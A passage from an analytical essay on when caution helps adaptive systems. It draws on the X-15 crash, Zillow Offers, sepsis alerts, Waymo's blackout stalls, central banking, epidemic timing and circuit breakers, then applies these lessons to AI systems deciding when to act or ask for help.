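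On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took the aircraft up for its 65th flight, which Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. A minute after launch, arcing in the motor of an experiment disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Nobody had tested the experiment under flight conditions. Warning lights came on and the pitch and roll dampers disengaged, but ground control kept telling Adams that he was doing well. The aircraft drifted sideways and went into a spin. Adams recovered after about half a minute. Seven seconds later, the adaptive controller began swinging the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move, and after another 17 seconds the aircraft broke up, killing Adams.

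Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program* (2008), blame the crash on a change that the controller could not compensate for. They simulated the aircraft and its controller, representing the electrical disturbance as one control surface suddenly losing 80% of its effectiveness. Changing the gain could not make up for this loss, and the simulated aircraft left its path and went into a spin. It completed the flight with a modern adaptive controller, which adjusts more settings and allows for the limits of the control surfaces. The researchers conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller.

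That conclusion is too strong, because the 80% loss is an assumed effect of the disturbance, and the simulation did not reproduce the recovery from the spin. Barshi and colleagues also found causes that no change to the controller would have removed. Adams apparently misread an instrument with two display modes, and ground control did not act on clear signs of malfunction.

Ground control and Adams each had a chance to be more cautious. Barshi and colleagues judge that the aircraft would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted the mission when the malfunctions appeared. That would have meant giving up the day's experiments. They also judge that Adams would probably have prevented the final oscillation if he had switched off the adaptive controller when he took manual control, as the procedure required. He would then have lost automatic damping when he was already overloaded.

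An adaptation ratio based on earlier flights would probably have given no warning, because the controller had handled dozens of re-entries and its measured capacity would have looked ample. But that capacity depended on a clear reading of the oscillation. After the spin, the control surfaces were moving as fast as they could, and the controller was already known to set its gain incorrectly in that condition.

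### Zillow's home purchases

Zillow, an American property website, started a business called Zillow Offers in 2018 to buy, renovate and resell homes. It had to forecast each home's sale price months ahead. House prices soared during the pandemic, and in November 2021 Zillow announced that it would close the business. According to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*, the company had decided that prices were too hard to forecast more than six months ahead and that the business needed too much capital.

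Zillow (2021) reduced the stated value of its homes by $304 million because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. Its Homes division lost $422 million before tax in that quarter, and the company planned to cut about a quarter of its staff. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated".

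The company was also buying homes much faster than it could sell them, with 9,680 bought and 3,032 sold in the quarter, according to Michigan Public (2021). At that pace, it would have needed more than nine months to sell the homes it bought that quarter. Zillow reported that its limited capacity to renovate and resell homes had pushed some sales into the next quarter. By expanding so quickly, Zillow lengthened the delay between buying and selling. As in the bread shop example, a perfect estimate of today's prices would not have helped with prices nine months later.

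Owning thousands of homes also gave Zillow little protection, because a shift in the whole market affects all of them at once. If its forecast had been off by 10% on each home, but with unrelated errors, the average error over 9,680 homes would have been only about 0.1%. The $304 million came to about $31,000 for each home the company bought that quarter.

Stopping also took time. Zillow paused the business two weeks before announcing the closure, but it expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to buy. Those homes were already under contract, so Zillow had to complete purchases based on forecasts it no longer trusted.

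Caution would have meant buying fewer homes or offering less for them, well before the pause. Zillow would have made less profit if prices had kept rising, and might have lost some customers. But buying less would not have put anyone in danger, and the company's website and advertising division earned $130 million before tax in the same quarter. Buying less is therefore consistent with both the speed view and the risk view, so the case doesn't help to choose between them. The evidence also comes mainly from the company, which had a reason to blame an unpredictable market rather than its own decision to expand.

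### Sepsis alerts in the first COVID-19 wave

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection. Many American hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that scores each patient's risk and alerts staff when the score is high. In spring 2020 the mix of patients changed within weeks, as hospitals cancelled planned operations and people with COVID-19 arrived. The model did not learn from the new patients, so staff had to make any adjustments.

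*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts in four health systems, with at most one per patient per day. It lined up the hospitals by the week of their first COVID-19 case.

| Week, relative to the first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
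| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Some of this rise occurred because some patients stayed away. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share from 9% to 14%. The remaining increase, to 21%, came from about 400 additional alerts a day.

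Nurses at the University of Michigan complained about the number of alerts, and the hospital system paused them in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient. Simple monitoring of the share of patients with an alert could have prompted a review a little earlier. That share had already begun to rise one week after the first case, when the number of alerts was still slightly lower than before.

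The hospital could not tell from the alert rate alone whether the model had become less accurate, because a high rate can have opposite explanations. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, sepsis occurred in 3.3% of hospital stays. The model caught 62% of those cases and wrongly flagged about 12% of the other stays, so it produced six false alerts for every true one and flagged about 14% of stays overall.

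Suppose this rate rises to 21%. Sepsis may have become more common while the model works as well as before. In that case, about 17% of patients have sepsis, and half of the alerts are right. Or sepsis may be as rare as before while the model flags more patients who don't have it, in which case only one alert in ten is right. Pausing the alerts would be a bad idea in the first case and probably a good one in the second.

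Either keeping the alerts on or pausing them could be considered cautious here. The pause returned the hospital to relying on its staff's judgement, a known default, and spared them interruptions when they had little time. But it removed a warning when a larger share of patients were seriously ill. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, which pools 18 studies of deaths, associates alert systems with a 19% lower risk of dying. If 15% of patients would otherwise die, that would be about three fewer deaths per 100 patients. The figure may not apply to a different alert system in a pandemic, and Wong and colleagues point out that staff procedures for sepsis mostly assume a bacterial infection. They also note that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when resources are short.

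The pause may well have been right, but as much because staff had limited time as because conditions were changing quickly. Raising the alert threshold would have been a milder option. It would have kept warnings for the highest-risk patients but missed more of the others.

### Many cars asking at once

Waymo's cars already had a rule for dark traffic lights before the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, but this time many more lights were dark at once, and for longer. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, according to Waymo.

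At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo product director Chinmay Jain said the cars had little trouble early in the blackout, but requests for confirmation mounted as it continued into the evening, The Voice of San Francisco reports. Jain acknowledged that the system's "cautious approach" had contributed to the problem. Waymo eventually paused the service, had the cars pull over and returned them to their depots in waves.

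A simple model explains why asking for help can work for years and then fail in an evening. Suppose $N$ cars each ask $a$ questions per hour while driving, and the helpers can answer $C$ questions per hour in total. If $Na$ is below $C$, answers come quickly. If it is above $C$, cars join the queue faster than they leave it. Waiting cars ask no new questions, so the queue stops growing when the remaining cars ask exactly as many questions as the helpers can answer. At that point

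$$\text{cars waiting} = N - \frac{C}{a}.$$

The table shows the result for 500 cars and helpers who can answer 120 questions per hour.

| Questions per car per hour | Questions per hour if all cars are driving | Cars waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | few | short |
| 0.3 | 150 | 100 | 50 minutes |
| 0.5 | 250 | 260 | 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 1 | 500 | 380 | 3 hours 10 minutes |

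A single learner's error rises smoothly as the world changes faster, but here there is a threshold, which depends on the ratio of questions to the helpers' capacity. A car can't work out this ratio from its own experience.

In normal times, cars request help for unrelated reasons, so the total number of requests is steady. If 100 requests are expected per hour, the actual number usually varies by only about 10, so capacity for 120 is enough most of the time. A blackout causes all the cars to request help at once for the same reason, and the theorems about asking for help don't cover that situation.

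Stalled cars can also make each helper's answer less useful. According to an analysis published by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, some robotaxis were blocking others, so helpers might need to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. A helper who answers requests in the order they arrive may release a car that still can't move.

One remedy is a time limit, after which a car that has waited two minutes treats the intersection as a four-way stop. In the example, this would keep at most about 16 of the 500 cars waiting at any moment, even at one question per car per hour. But about 370 crossings an hour would go ahead without confirmation, and their safety would depend on the four-way-stop rule.

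Waymo's updates about power cuts aim to reduce how often its cars request remote help. The company also promised to improve its emergency procedures and its training for first responders. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Jain told the hearing that the company analyses demand for remote help and can increase the supply to match. More helpers could handle more requests at once, but they have to be available within minutes, and past demand is a poor guide to how many would be needed in the first citywide blackout.

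In an interview with Fortune, Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University blamed the company's operational management rather than the cars' software. Missy Cummings of George Mason University said the outage showed the need to regulate remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

The public record of the harm is incomplete. At a conference held by the state regulator in January, a Waymo representative said that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". He cited trade secrets in declining to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). SFMTA, the city's transport agency, told the regulator that it had counted three events in which driverless cars directly affected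 the Fire Department's response, but that the city's own records were incomplete. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo apologised at the March hearing, and both sides agreed that first responders too often had to move disabled cars.

Regulators have since moved both to restrict robotaxis and to expand their use. Proposed federal standards would keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*). In August the state regulator approved Waymo's expansion across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). In November a state order took Waymo's cars off California's freeways after encounters with construction zones (KTVU, 2026, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent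 hazard'*). That order addressed a different problem with a different form of caution, since keeping cars off a road in advance doesn't require anyone to answer questions in real time.

The fleet's adaptation ratio was very high during the blackout because the cars' behaviour took days to change, while congestion built up within hours. A rule that made the cars ask for help more often when the ratio was high would have made the queue longer.

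### What recorded failures leave out

These cases are well documented because something went wrong, which makes them a poor basis for estimating how often caution helps. The three X-15 aircraft, for example, made 199 flights, and the only fatal one was among the 65 flown by the aircraft with the adaptive controller. If the adaptive and fixed controllers had been equally safe, there would still have been about a one in three chance that the accident happened to that aircraft. It also had different cockpit displays, so even a clearer difference in accident rates would not have isolated the controller's effect.

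Accident reports also contain little information about false alarms. Aborting the flight when the warning lights came on would probably have saved Adams. But whether to abort every flight with such a warning depends on how many other flights had one and landed safely.

Losses from too much caution often go unrecorded. Suppose a rule for driverless cars prevents 20 crashes a year and causes 2,000 needless stops. Crash reports from the year before the rule would include all 20 crashes, but no one would have reported the stops. A home-buying company that stops buying too early has no write-down to explain to investors. Waymo's needless stops became news only because so many happened on the same evening.

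The blackout alone refutes the claim that asking a human is always the safer choice, and the X-15's earlier flights show that a controller can misjudge its own stability even while testing it continuously. But none of the cases varies the adaptation ratio alone, so they can't show whether a high ratio is itself a reason for caution. A fleet operator could gather better evidence by recording every request for help, including those that ended uneventfully, along with how long the car waited and what would have happened if it had followed its default.

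## Institutions in crises: central banks, epidemics and market halts

Central banks have argued for almost sixty years about how strongly to act when they are uncertain about a changing economy. They set interest rates using figures that are weeks or months old, and the rates take a year or more to fully affect prices. Governments in an epidemic and stock exchanges in a crash have also had to choose between acting and holding back, with similar delays on shorter time scales.

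### When small steps are right

The economist Brainard (1967) made the classic case for small steps in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*. He argued that a central bank that is unsure how strongly a rate change will work should change rates by less than its best estimate suggests. This applies the cautious rule from control engineering to economic policy.

Brainard also argued that a policymaker with a single goal should usually use several instruments. If an instrument has an estimated effect of 1 with a variance of 1, using it alone leaves half of the average squared deviation from the target. With two such instruments whose errors are unrelated, the bank can act at 67% strength in total and leave only a third.

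Söderström (2002), in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters*, found an important exception. If the bank is unsure how long inflation will persist, it may need to act more strongly, because any inflation it leaves in place makes the future more uncertain. A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose inflation will be $x$ points above target unless the bank acts, and a fraction $\rho$ of the excess carries over from each year to the next. The bank acts once, reducing the excess by $u$ at a cost of $\lambda u^2$ in lost jobs and output. If the harm in each year is the square of the remaining excess, the total loss is

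$$S\,(x-u)^2 + \lambda u^2, \qquad S = 1 + \rho^2 + \rho^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

and the best reduction is $u = xS/(S+\lambda)$. When $\rho$ is uncertain, the bank uses the average of $S$ over the possible values. The table shows the result for an excess of 4 points and $\lambda = 2$.

| What the bank believes about $\rho$ | Best reduction in inflation |
|---|---|
| 0.5 for certain | 1.6 points |
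| 0.1 or 0.9, equally likely | 2.4 points |
| 0.1 or 0.9, planning for the worse case | 2.9 points |

The average persistence is 0.5 in both of the first two rows, but the uncertain bank acts more strongly because the extra harm if inflation hardly fades is far greater than the harm avoided if it fades quickly. According to *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (2023), Roger Craine found this exception in a simpler model in 1979, and economists later confirmed it in more complex ones.

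The last row is based on robust control, an engineering method that Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought into economics. Like Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, the planner picks the action whose worst result is least bad. This often means acting strongly against inflation, because the worst case is usually that inflation persists. It can also mean acting less, for example if the worst case is that a rate rise has a much stronger effect than expected. A central bank therefore needs to know what it is uncertain about, which neither a single measure of uncertainty nor a single adaptation ratio can show.

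*A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy* (Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver, 2020) raises another objection, that businesses can anticipate a central bank's caution. Suppose inflation equals what businesses expect, plus a shock of 1 point, minus half a point for every point by which the bank raises its interest rate. If businesses forecast correctly, expected and actual inflation are equal, so the bank has to raise its rate by 2 points to cancel the whole shock. A bank that raises its rate by 1 point for every point of excess inflation makes that rise when inflation is 2 points too high. A bank that responds half as strongly needs the same rise, but makes it only when inflation is 4 points too high.

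If businesses take time to recognise the shock, the central bank can start cautiously but must eventually raise its rate to the same level, according to Banque de France's *A pitfall of cautiousness* (2024).

### Powell's two exceptions

At the annual Jackson Hole conference in August 2018, the chair of the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, compared policymaking to steering by stars that keep moving (Powell, 2018, *Monetary Policy in a Changing Economy*). One of these stars is the natural rate of unemployment, roughly the lowest rate the economy can sustain without rising inflation. Nobody can observe it directly, and many forecasters had lowered their estimates by about a percentage point in the preceding years, a difference of about 1.6 million jobs.

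Powell described two periods when the Federal Reserve's estimates were wrong. From 1965 to the early 1980s, it believed that unemployment could safely go much lower than hindsight suggests, and inflation reached double digits. In 1996 it made the opposite error. Unemployment had fallen below the level the bank considered safe, and many policymakers wanted to raise rates, but Alan Greenspan, then the chair, persuaded them to wait one more meeting, and then another. They raised rates only once between mid-1996 and late 1998, while a measure of inflation that excludes food and energy fell from 1.8% to 1.3%.

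Greenspan was right that productivity was rising, but he was acting on a hunch. Powell notes that waiting was less dangerous than it had been in the 1970s, because by then people expected any rise in inflation to be temporary. If Greenspan had been wrong, the bank would probably have had time to correct the mistake. This supports the risk view, since the case for waiting depended on how much harm a late response would do.

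Powell summarised Brainard's principle as advice to "start with a somewhat smaller dose" of a medicine whose effects are uncertain. He then named two situations in which doing too little is worse than doing too much. The first is when a central bank is trying to prevent a severe event such as a financial crisis. The second is when people begin to lose confidence that inflation will return to normal, because a weak response could deepen their doubt.

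The first exception applied within two years. On Sunday 15 March 2020, as the pandemic shut down parts of the economy, the Federal Reserve cut its interest rate to nearly zero. Two days later it announced emergency lending to support the market for short-term debt.

### The test of 2021 and 2022

Responding to rising prices was harder. Annual US consumer price inflation rose from 2.6% in March 2021 to 7.0% in December and peaked at 9.1% in June 2022. The Federal Reserve kept its interest rate near zero until March 2022. In August 2021, Powell argued that the increase in inflation came mainly from goods and services the pandemic had disrupted. If the increase was temporary, higher rates would slow the economy only after the need for them had passed.

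That argument is sound if the shock fades quickly, but nobody knew whether it would. Söderström's result concerns this kind of uncertainty and supported an earlier response. Powell's second exception gave a weaker signal, because long-term inflation expectations had risen only slightly. But a bank that waits for expectations to drift before acting strongly may act only after the damage it wants to prevent has occurred.

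Keeping the rate unchanged was also less cautious than it looked. Borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms when inflation rises and the interest rate stays the same. Measured against inflation over the previous year, the real interest rate fell from about −2.5% in March 2021 to about −7% in December. The fall was smaller measured against expected inflation, but the policy still became more stimulating.

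The Federal Reserve then had to move fast, raising its rate by 4.25 percentage points between March and December 2022, including four consecutive increases of 0.75 points. This fits the prediction that a central bank can start cautiously but must eventually catch up. The rapid increases also caused losses on bonds that helped bring down Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023.

The delay has a reasonable defence. Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard concluded in 2023 that most of the early inflation came from energy, food and shortages, which higher interest rates could have done little about in time. Inflation fell to about 3% by mid-2023, while unemployment stayed below 4%. Raising rates somewhat earlier would probably have reduced inflation, but the outcome was much better than in the 1970s.

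In a guide to its policy review, the Federal Reserve (2025) notes that nothing in its 2020 strategy prevented a forceful response to inflation. That is true of 2022, but it does not explain the slow start in 2021. The Fed also acknowledges that it designed the strategy for a world of low interest rates and low inflation. Brookings' *The Fed does listen* likewise traces the strategy to the Fed's struggle to raise inflation to 2%. The Fed had adapted its strategy to the previous decade, and the strategy was out of date within about a year.

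The 2025 review therefore looked for strategies that would work under a wide range of conditions. Policymakers separately discussed what they had learned about inflation and how to deal with uncertainty and risk (programme in Reeve 2025, *Fed Framework Review*). The revised strategy dropped the promise to make up for low inflation by letting it run above 2% afterwards. It also commits the Fed to act forcefully to keep long-term expectations stable. In June 2025, the European Central Bank likewise called for forceful or persistent action when inflation moves far from its target for a sustained period. Timing remains a problem because a bank has to wait to confirm that a deviation is sustained.

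### Waiting for evidence in an epidemic

Delay does more harm in an epidemic because infections multiply. If they double every $T$ days, a delay of $D$ days multiplies them by $2^{D/T}$. For example, if infections double every three days and take nine days to appear in the official figures, the number of infections grows eightfold during that delay.

| Day | New infections reported | New infections actually occurring |
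|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 800 |
| 3 | 200 | 1,600 |
| 6 | 400 | 3,200 |
| 9 | 800 | 6,400 |

Even if every infection eventually appears in the figures, the outbreak is always eight times as large as it looks. Officials who wait until day 6 for clearer evidence face four times as many new infections as on day 0. If their measures then stop all growth at once, reported infections keep rising until day 15, so the measures seem to be failing.

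The same delay gives officials false reassurance when they relax their measures. *COVID-19 Projections*, from Columbia University's Mailman School of Public Health, warned of this in May 2020, when American cases were falling because of restrictions that states had begun to lift. In its simulations, responding to a rebound after three weeks instead of two led to 23,110 more deaths by July.

Fast growth also lowers the certainty officials should require before acting, which is the urgency view's central argument. Suppose that a week's wait would reveal whether an outbreak is real, and that a week of needless restrictions does as much harm as a real outbreak would if officials acted immediately. If infections double every seven days, waiting doubles the harm from a real outbreak, so officials should act at once if they think it more than 50% likely to be real. If infections double every three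 days, waiting multiplies the harm by five, and a 20% chance is enough.

Columbia researchers Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman estimated how many lives earlier action would have saved in the United States. They fitted a model of the virus's spread to data on reported cases, deaths and people's movements. They then reran it as if the measures that took effect from 15 March 2020 had begun earlier, and counted the simulated deaths up to 3 May.

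| | Deaths avoided, one week earlier | Deaths avoided, two weeks earlier |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 32,335 (49%) | 59,351 (91%) |
| New York area | 16,950 (78%) | 21,175 (97%) |

By the simple formula above, a 78% reduction from acting a week earlier corresponds to a doubling time of about 3.2 days. The national figure corresponds to about seven days, probably because the virus was spreading more slowly in many other places.

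These estimates assume that people would have changed their behaviour just as much a week earlier, when far fewer had died. Columbia University's Mailman School of Public Health acknowledges that compliance might have been lower and that uncertainty, economic concerns and logistics slow real decisions. Johns Hopkins' *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, a review of an early version of the study, notes that the study treats all the measures as a single package. It therefore can't show whether closing schools, for example, was worthwhile.

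Studies in other countries also found that timing mattered. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* estimates that England's first wave killed 48,600 people, and that the toll would have been 25,600 if lockdown had started a week earlier and 132,800 if it had started a week later. Because a week's delay would have added 84,200 deaths and starting a week earlier would have prevented only 23,000, someone unsure of the right date should lean towards the earlier one.

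Starting England's measures a week earlier could also have cut the time in full lockdown from 69 days to 35, according to *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*. But according to the first English study, an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the government had also acted earlier in the autumn. Deaths in the first wave are therefore an incomplete measure of the benefit of acting earlier.

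Early action can also be a mistake. In 1976, the American government responded to a swine flu outbreak at an army base by vaccinating more than 40 million people. The feared pandemic never came, and the government stopped the campaign after some of those vaccinated developed a rare nerve disorder. When evidence is weak, restrictions that officials can lift after a week are safer than a treatment nobody can undo.

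A lockdown is hard to classify under the five forms of caution. It tightens the safety limits on contact between people, but it is also a much larger intervention than letting them meet as usual. In the example, officials need nine days to see infections that double every three days, so their adaptation ratio is about 3 if they need to respond within one doubling. If they were told to be more cautious because of this ratio, they still would not know whether to close the schools or wait for better data.

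### Stopping the market

Stock exchanges have made caution automatic. When prices fall too fast, a circuit breaker stops trading so that people have time to gather information and decide what to do. American exchanges introduced the rule in 1988, after the Dow Jones index had fallen 22.6% in one day. Under the present rule, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7%, and again if it falls 13%, but neither halt can begin after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

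The original limits show how a fixed safety rule can become too strict even if no one tightens it. They were set in index points, and the first was 250 points, or 12% of the index. By October 1997, exchanges had raised it to 350 points, but the index had grown so much that this was only 4.5%. The market had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. On 27 October, the market hit the limit and trading stopped for half an hour. Within 24 minutes of reopening, the market fell to a second limit and closed for the day. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, concluded that the limits were much too low, and exchanges switched to percentages.

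The rule next stopped the market in March 2020, four times in ten days. The table's figures come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by exchanges, an industry regulator and advisers from trading firms. Trading opens at 9:30 a.m.

| Date | Start of halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
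| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The group concluded that the halts appeared to calm the market without causing harm. Every share in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and prices then fluctuated less. But three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, when trading is usually most volatile, so some of this calming would probably have happened anyway.

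Traders may also sell faster when they expect a halt. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) explains this "magnet effect" with a model of investors who know that they can't sell once trading stops. As the price nears the limit, some rush to sell, which pushes the price closer and makes others rush too. According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, the researchers tested the model on trades in S&P 500 futures, which are bets on the index, from 2013 to 2020, and found that volatility rose faster and faster as prices approached a limit.

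The trading data alone can't show that the limit caused this, because markets usually get close to a limit just after very bad news. The model isolates the limit's effect by comparing the same market with and without a circuit breaker, but that comparison depends on the model's assumptions about investors.

The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group found no evidence at 7% or 13% of a magnet effect, in which prices fall faster as they approach the limit that triggers a halt. It reasoned partly that prices kept falling after each halt and so did not seem tied to the 7% limit. But a further fall after a halt doesn't rule out a faster fall before it. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, studied nine halts in six countries in March 2020 and found that prices moved considerably faster beforehand. They also found lower trading volume and greater stability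 in most cases, so a halt may both speed up a fall and calm the market.

China's experience with market halts was much worse. On 4 January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes if the market fell 5% and for the rest of the day if it fell 7%. The market reached the first limit that afternoon and the second about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January, trading ended for the day less than half an hour after the market opened. According to Shine's *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated markets plunge*, the regulator had defended the rule on 5 January, saying that the market needed time to adapt. It suspended the rule on the evening of 7 January.

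Investors complained that the limits were too low and too close together, according to Gulf Times' *China circuit breaker slammed for stoking volatility*. American regulators had reached the same conclusion in 1997. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would end trading for the day, so Chinese traders had a strong reason to sell at once.

Research on the Chinese halts supports part of this explanation. Jian, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* that price jumps became more likely in the futures market as a halt approached, but neither the probability of a fall nor overall volatility changed much. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the share market and delayed price adjustment.

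A good limit is wider in a market whose prices normally move more. Chen also recommends looking for direct signs that trading has broken down, since a large fall can be a correct response to bad news. He saw no obvious signs of a breakdown in March 2020 and told Vereckey that the market "probably would have been fine without the trading halts".

### Rigid organisations and fast ones

Organisations can also become cautious without deciding to. In 1981, Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton reviewed research on responses to threats. They argued that people under threat tend to consider less information and rely on well-learned habits, while organisations concentrate control at the top. They called this threat rigidity.

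In their view, rigidity can help when the threat is familiar, because the old response still works, but it is harmful when the world has changed so much that the old response no longer fits. A practised routine helps a fire crew at an ordinary house fire, but may be dangerous if the building contains an unfamiliar chemical. Their thesis describes a tendency rather than a law, because it combines evidence from very different settings, including laboratory studies of stress and accounts of failing companies.

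Kathleen Eisenhardt reached a more encouraging conclusion in a 1989 study of how eight American microcomputer companies made major decisions while technology and competition were changing rapidly. The companies that decided quickly used more information than the slow ones and compared more alternatives. They followed current operating figures closely, and their chief executives relied especially on one or two experienced advisers. When managers disagreed, they tried to reach agreement, and if they couldn't, the chief executive or the responsible manager decided. The companies that made fast decisions this way also performed better.

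Eight companies are too few to show that speed caused their success. Managers also described many of the decisions after they knew how things had turned out. And a successful company may find it easier to decide quickly.

The two studies are compatible, because one describes how organisations often react to a threat and the other how some succeeded in a fast-moving industry. The organisations differ most in how they use information. A rigid organisation takes in less information just when its old knowledge becomes unreliable, while Eisenhardt's fast companies kept their information up to date and had alternatives ready if the first choice failed. In terms of the adaptation ratio, these companies increased the speed at which they could adapt. An AI system that responded to a high ratio only by returning to familiar actions would behave more like the rigid organisations.

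### From institutions to AI systems

Like these institutions, AI systems act on information that is already old, and their defaults can go out of date, as the Federal Reserve's 2020 strategy and the exchanges' point limits did. People can also anticipate their caution. A fraudster who knows that a bank's system blocks an account after five suspicious payments can make four large ones and move on, much as traders sell before a halt.

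The comparison is weaker when many copies of one AI system work at once. Suppose 10,000 copies each have a 1% chance of misreading a new situation. If their errors are unrelated, about 100 copies will be wrong, and the others may notice. If they all share the same flaw, there is a 99% chance that none will be wrong and a 1% chance that all will be. Powell considers the diversity of views on the Federal Reserve's committee one of its great strengths, and identical copies lack that diversity. But an operator can have a few copies try a new response first, while a central bank has only one economy to set rates for.

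AI systems can also act much faster than these institutions. The Federal Reserve's committee normally meets eight times a year, while an agent that acts once a second could take 900 actions during a 15-minute trading halt. A pause that gives people time to think could hold up a lot of work. A late pause could be worse. In March 2020, staff at the main American futures exchange manually halted trading about a minute after each halt began on the stock exchanges, and about 4,400 contracts were traded in those gaps.

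A trading halt also stops everyone at once. American exchanges suspended more than 9,000 shares and funds together, so nobody could gain by trading on another exchange. An AI system that pauses alone lacks this protection. Traffic keeps moving around a stopped self-driving car, and an attacker inside a computer network can keep working while the security system is paused. Pausing is safer when the operator can also stop the process around the system, for example by freezing a payment or locking a database.

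The people who decide how cautious to be may not be the ones who suffer if they are wrong. Late interest rate rises hurt households whose wages lag behind prices, and a trading halt hurts investors who urgently need cash. A company may profit from an AI system that acts quickly and endangers bystanders, or protect itself with one that stops often, even if it blocks a fire engine. The system loses nothing either way, so its developer must decide how much weight to give each kind of harm. In the epidemic example, the right choice depended on comparing a week of needless restrictions with the harm from an outbreak. An elected government has to defend that comparison to the people whose shops and schools it closes, but a developer can build a similar comparison into a system without telling the people it affects.

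## Training a system to judge whether it is keeping up

A developer can decide how much weight an AI system gives to each kind of harm, but the system still has to judge in each case whether its knowledge is recent enough to act on. It must estimate how fast the relevant part of the world is changing, how fast the system itself recovers from a change, and how much harm an error would do. Each estimate needs its own training data.

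### Three estimates

A system can use dated records to learn how quickly facts change. Suppose a purchasing agent saves 1,000 supplier prices, checks them again after 30 days and finds that 260 have changed. If changes come at a constant rate, about 1% of prices change each day, so a week-old price has about a 7% chance of being wrong. The agent needs a separate estimate for each kind of fact, because suppliers change their addresses much less often than their prices. It should also ignore changes that don't affect its choice, such as an equal price rise at every supplier.

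To learn how fast it recovers, the system needs practice with changes of different sizes and a record of how long each recovery took. If an exercise ends after ten days and the system still hasn't recovered, its entry should be "more than ten days". Leaving such cases out would make the system seem to recover faster than it does, which is the flaw in Tomashevskiy's measure of capacity.

The system can't learn from its own results alone how much harm its errors cause, because the worst errors are rare and their consequences often don't appear in those results. Insurance claims, incident reports and the people who would suffer the harm can supply better data. These data also need to cover harm from delay, since a system trained only on the harm from acting will stop too often.

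Suppose the purchasing agent's market changes at random, once every 100 days on average, and the agent makes bad purchases until it has recovered. If recovery takes 5 days, there is a 5% chance at any moment that the agent is still catching up. If it takes 50 days, the chance is 39%. Asking a human costs £2 and a bad purchase loses £20, so the agent should ask when the chance of a bad purchase is above 10%. An agent that recovers in 5 days should act alone, and one that takes 50 days should ask. If a bad purchase lost £1,000, both should ask, and if it lost £3, neither should. The two agents' adaptation ratios are 0.05 and 0.5, so an alarm set at a ratio of 1 would not go off in any of these cases.

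### A range that widens after misses

A system can also check whether it is keeping up by counting how often its recent forecasts were wrong. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, uses past errors to put a range around each forecast. Suppose a delivery company's past forecasts were off by 0 to 20 minutes, with every error in that range equally common. Since 90% of those errors were 18 minutes or less, the company can be right 90% of the time by giving each arrival time a margin of 18 minutes either way. Conformal prediction works with any forecasting method, but only if future errors follow the same pattern as past ones, which they won't if a bridge closes.

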